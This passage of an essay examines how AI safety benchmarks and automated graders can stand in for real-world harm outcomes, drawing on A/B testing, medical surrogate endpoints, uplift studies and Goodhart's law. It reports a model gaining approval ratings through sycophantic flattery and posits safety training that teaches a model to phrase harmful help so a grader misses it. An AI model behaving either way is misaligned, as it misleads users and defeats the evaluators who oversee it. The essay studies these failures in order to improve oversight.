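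User approval was an especially poor surrogate here because OpenAI had also used it in training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model can raise its ratings through flattery. OpenAI then treated the higher ratings in the A/B test as evidence in favor of the update. Each change had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, before combining them.

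OpenAI's A/B tests were randomized trials, like CAST, which counted deaths. But OpenAI's tests measured users' approval, not whether the update led people to take bad advice or act rashly.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. A surrogate used only to block releases doesn't have to be as good, because its false alarms waste time and money but don't put a harmful model in front of users.

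### Changes in a score and changes in an outcome

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four claims about an automated score. Which of them a company has evidence for determines when it can skip the A/B test and release a change because the score has improved.

| Level | What the claim means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The automated grader agrees with people about individual answers | Human grades of the same answers |
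| Cross-system | The test ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores and people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one trial, the score captures the whole effect of the change on each user | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial | Changes that improve the score more also improve the outcome more | Many past changes, with both effects measured |

The decision to skip a trial depends on the trial-level claim, and agreement with human graders does not establish that claim. Suppose an AI grader recognizes 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate for the old and new versions of a chatbot, its mistakes only shrink each measured improvement by 15%. But if it recognizes just 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and the true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%, the measured share will fall by a quarter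 of a percentage point. The grader would still agree with people on roughly 90% of the answers from each version, and running more tests would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

A safety intervention could look effective if it teaches a model to phrase harmful help so subtly that the grader misses more of it.

Unit-level evidence, where Prentice's criterion applies, doesn't establish the trial-level claim either. Schultzberg proves this with an artificial case. Every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score, but a coin flip for each change determines whether a higher score helps or hurts them. Prentice's criterion holds in every trial, but the score can't predict whether the next change will help. Similarly, a chatbot's confidence might help people when the model is accurate and harm them when it isn't.

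### How noise hides a good surrogate

A company that looks for a trial-level association in its own records can easily underestimate it. Schultzberg's example is a customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of the chatbot's replies that an AI grader judges to have solved the problem, and the outcome is the share of customers who need no further help within a week. For many past changes, the company has measured the effect on the score and the effect on the outcome, each with some sampling error.

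The *reliability* of a set of measured effects is the share of their variation that is real. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the errors add 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the errors add another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Noise can lower the estimated R² enough that evaluators might discard a fairly good surrogate. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² reduces this bias. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

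Even if the true R² is 0.6, the company can skip few A/B tests. If it accepts at most a 10% risk that a change hurts customers, it can release the change without a test only if the score rises by at least 2.94 points. It can reject a change without a test if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. About 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, so the other 80% still need a test.

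The company also has to analyze different kinds of change separately. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes. Within each group, the score is unrelated to the outcome, but one group has higher averages on both. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81. Benchmark comparisons across very different models are the extreme case of this pooling.

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measures were fairly reliable, but across 183 headline changes the corrected R² was only 0.023. The clarity rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale for a company to release a headline without a trial, so every change would have gone to an A/B test. This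 is a weak test of AI scores in general, because a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. It does show that the method can rule out replacing trials when the evidence is poor.

### Random audits

Once a company starts releasing changes based on the score alone, it stops collecting data on how those changes affect users. Schultzberg simulates what happens if developers then find ways to raise the score that don't help users. In the simulation, score gains of more than 2 points begin to leave users worse off than smaller gains do. The company still releases about 19 of every 150 changes without a trial. It expects at most 10% of these untested releases to hurt users, but 31% do.

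The company still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these tests detect the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. If it also tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detects the problem in 96% of runs. The selection has to be random because a company that tests only the changes it already suspects will learn little about the rest.

Schultzberg's audits serve a similar purpose to confirmatory trials after accelerated approval in medicine. The audits require fewer resources because they cover only some of the changes and run while users have the new version. For the same reasons, they suit mistakes that a company can undo.

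### A procedure for measures of harm

In Schultzberg's examples, the company already measures the outcome routinely. Harm is harder to measure, but the same method can be applied to it in five steps.

1. Name the target harm and the class of interventions. "Biological risk" is too vague to measure, while "a novice completes these three laboratory tasks" is specific enough. If nobody can measure the target harm itself, researchers should validate the score against the closest outcome they can measure and state separately why they expect that outcome to predict the harm. New models and new filters belong in different classes.

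2. Collect paired effects, measuring the effect of each intervention on both the cheap measure and the costly one. The set should include models that failed their safety tests, which researchers would have to study under controlled conditions. Companies release only models that pass, and Schultzberg shows that selection of this kind can make a true R² of 0.6 look like a perfect 1 after the noise correction.

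3. Correct for noise, and use separate data for the two measures. In the study of 20 medical chatbots outlined earlier, even a perfect surrogate would have an observed R² of 0.86, so an observed 0.5 would imply a true value of about 0.58. The correction fails if the same errors affect both measures. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.86. An AI grader that scores both measures could cause this.

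4. Test the relation on a new generation of models. Researchers should fix their predictions before measuring the outcome, as the developers of the CiPA heart-drug test did with their cut-offs. If the old relation still holds, a line through the predicted and observed effects will have a slope near 1 and pass close to zero.

5. Set an expiry date. Progression-free survival became a much weaker surrogate in colorectal cancer once patients had better drugs to take afterward, and new AI tools could have the same effect within months. The validation should also lapse early if a model scores above the range of those in the study, or if developers begin training on the measure.

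### The pairs that exist

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether AI models help people with harmful tasks. Five of them report a total of nine uplift ratios, all for biological threats. The tasks differ too much to put all nine ratios on one plot. Two of the evaluations report ratios for three Anthropic models each, the most of any. On a virus reconstruction task, the ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. On drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, they were 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4.

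These figures are noisy. An earlier Anthropic report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for the same kind of planning task, well above the later 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues found no published sample sizes for either set of three, so outsiders can't apply the noise correction.

| Harm | Cheap measure | Costly measure | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Benchmark score | People's uplift on a planning or virus-reconstruction task | 3 models in each of two sets |
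| Bad medical advice | Exam questions | Choice of care by people using the model | 3 models |
| Political persuasion | Change in opinion | Signing a petition | 15 conditions in one experiment, 8 in another |

We can conclude almost nothing about trial-level association from three pairs of benchmark score and uplift, as in the biology sets and the Oxford medical trial. A benchmark unrelated to uplift would still rank three models in the same order as their uplift one time in six.

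With seven pairs, researchers could show that an observed correlation of 0.8 was above zero. To meet the German standard for cancer surrogates, they would need about 15 pairs if the observed correlation was 0.95 and about 86 if it was 0.90. These counts assume little noise in each pair. The persuasion data therefore come closest to being useful, and they already provide evidence against using opinion change as a surrogate for signing.

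### Proposals for better evidence

In a METR post, Righetti proposes running human trials twice a year. This would supply more pairs of benchmark and trial results, because companies would check their benchmarks against each new trial. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, the total would be $3.8 million a year. Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than staff, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. Companies could share the cost, or government AI institutes could run the trials.

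Righetti notes that most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. Five models per trial would supply ten pairs a year. But if Active Site had divided its 153 participants among five models and a control group, each group would have had about 25 people. At a 5% success rate, only about one person per group would have finished the core sequence. Growing cells would be a more practical outcome, because about two thirds of people with AI succeeded at it. Even then, if the models' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, nearly half of the observed variance between groups would be noise. The trials would have to be several times larger to validate a benchmark.

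Such data would also suit the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for predicting uplift, which amounts to a trial-level analysis. They would save human trials for spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. Schultzberg's audits suggest that researchers should pick the spot checks at random from the models with low predicted uplift, because testing only those with high predicted uplift would miss any dangerous models that the regression wrongly rates as safe.

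Vaccaro and colleagues give two conflicting standards for safe stand-in tasks. In the main text they ask for an R² above 0.25, but their appendix recommends a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. The appendix also includes a formula for the chance that a safe task is a valid stand-in. In their example, a task with a similarity of 0.78 to a dangerous one has an 88% chance. But they chose the formula's numbers for illustration, and the same numbers would give a task with no similarity at all a 68% chance, so researchers need to fit the formula to real data before anyone uses it.

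Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had already identified, and 68% used only single exchanges with a model. Only 34% specified which risks they covered. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, most of them about the benchmarks themselves. They want designers to list what a benchmark leaves out, report uncertainty and update the questions with the help of the people affected.

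Yu and colleagues also show how to connect a score to a financial loss. In one example, a model answers 0.6% of manipulated requests for copyrighted text, and such requests make up about 1% of 3.6 million queries a year. About 0.2% of the violations lead to legal action, and the average award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of about $14,000 a year. Critics can challenge each figure separately, but the estimate is only as reliable as its least reliable figure, and Yu and colleagues present it as a rough illustration.

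A similar estimate for teenagers' conversations about suicide attempts gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Both models responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but it would mislead anyone trying to choose the safer model.

Raman and colleagues propose that each benchmark's designers fill in a "BenchmarkCard" that records their assumptions. For the Oxford scenarios, the card would record that doctors wrote complete descriptions, that the model received them in a single message, and that its answer counted as the final decision. A hospital planning a chatbot for patients could then see that none of this would hold for its own users. Raman and colleagues also cite a study in which health workers preferred notes they had written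 with an LLM's help but became no better at testing the patients who needed testing. A card could list the workers' opinion as a proxy, but it took an outcome study to show that it was a poor one.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that the law require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests. Outside experts would review these assumptions, and regulators could halt development if the defense was inadequate. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions, so the requirement could also stop a lot of harmless work.

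A less ambitious approach keeps the direct measure of harm and uses the surrogate to make the estimate more precise. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) studies cases where researchers have an AI model's prediction for everyone but the true outcome for only some. Suppose doctors review 500 randomly chosen conversations for harmful advice, and an AI grader scores those and 50,000 more. If the AI's scores show more harm on average in the 500 than in the full set, the doctors' sample was probably worse than average, and researchers can lower their estimate accordingly. If the correlation between the AI's scores and the doctors' is 0.7, this adjustment improves precision about as much as doubling the number of conversations the doctors review.

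With a large sample, Ji and colleagues' method does no worse than ignoring the AI's predictions, even if the predictions are bad. It also doesn't need a trial-level association, because researchers measure the true outcome again each time. But it needs some true outcomes. If the 500 conversations contain no harmful advice, researchers can't tell from the doctors' reviews whether the AI grader would recognize it.

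### Optimizing the measure

All of these methods estimate a relation that can change when developers try to improve the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks, whose scores can rise because a model trained on the questions, a company reports only its best results, or training catered to the raters' tastes.

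A safety score tends to overstate the safety of a model chosen for scoring well, even if nobody cheats. Suppose half of the variation in the score reflects real safety and half is luck, and a company picks the highest-scoring of 100 versions of a model. That version will probably be safer than average, but only by about half as much as its score suggests. Training a model to raise its score can make the score even more misleading, because training can produce behavior that earlier versions never showed, such as flattery that raises approval ratings.

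Developers usually respond by replacing the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this treats each failure as a separate technical problem, even though developers' competition over public scores keeps causing new failures. It calls for oversight that can detect when its own measures are becoming less accurate. Schultzberg's random audits are one way to do this.

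The ICML 2026 talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* draws on the steam-engine governor to explain when optimization stops working. As the philosopher Naftali Weinberger explains in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), the governor has two balls on arms that spin with the engine. When a factory attaches another loom, the engine slows, the arms drop, and a valve lets in more steam. Weinberger says it is more accurate to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to demand than as holding the speed constant, the usual description, because the speed still varies a little with the load.

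On this account, developers who optimize a surrogate also rely on each rise in the score bringing a rise in what they care about, because they keep the changes that raise the score. The overall correlation between the two can stay high after this stops happening. Suppose 20 updates each raise a chatbot's approval score and the quality of its advice by one point. The next five also raise approval by one point each, but lower quality by one point each. Across all 26 versions, including the original, the correlation between approval and quality is still 0.94, although each of the last five updates made the advice worse. Developers should therefore check the latest changes separately, especially if they have been optimizing the score.

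### Objections to the analogy

The most serious objection is that nobody can collect data on the worst outcomes, so researchers can validate only the earlier steps toward them. One reply is an argument from necessity, which doesn't require data on those outcomes. If causing an outbreak requires a particular skill, and people with the model still can't perform a safe task that requires the same skill, then the model hasn't enabled them to cause one.

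But Barnett and Thiergart point out that it fails if there is another route to the harm. For example, an attacker might hire a technician and not need the skill the test measured. They think experts may be able to rule out such routes for human attackers, but they see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no person would think of.

Another objection is that models change faster than researchers can run trials. The usual reply is that a trial can validate a benchmark even if the models it tested are out of date, provided the relation between score and outcome holds for newer models. Righetti limits this reply to releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening its safeguards after a bad result. A company can't do that once people have downloaded a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart add that there may be few generations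 of models left before they become dangerous, which would leave little time to learn whether the predictions work.

Unlike a patient's heart, attackers also adapt deliberately to get around a safeguard. If each serious attempt to get past a filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, testers who make 500 attempts have a 39% chance of finding a way through. Attackers who make 100,000 attempts will almost certainly find one, and they can then share it.

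Companies can reduce this problem by giving testers more access than attackers will have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers use versions without safety training and retrain the model themselves. If people still can't do harm with such a version, getting past the filter on the public one won't help them much. This method works only while the underlying model is weak. Once the model is dangerous without its safeguards, safety depends on those safeguards, and tests of them cover only the attacks people have thought of so far.

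Finally, trial-level association requires many comparable interventions, but the release of a major AI model is a single event. Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as past changes, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities. The assumption is more reasonable for safeguards, because a company can test dozens of filters on the same model. Companies can also release a model to randomly chosen users first and compare them with the rest. This would work for bad medical advice, which mostly harms the person who asked for it, but not for an epidemic, which would reach people in both groups.
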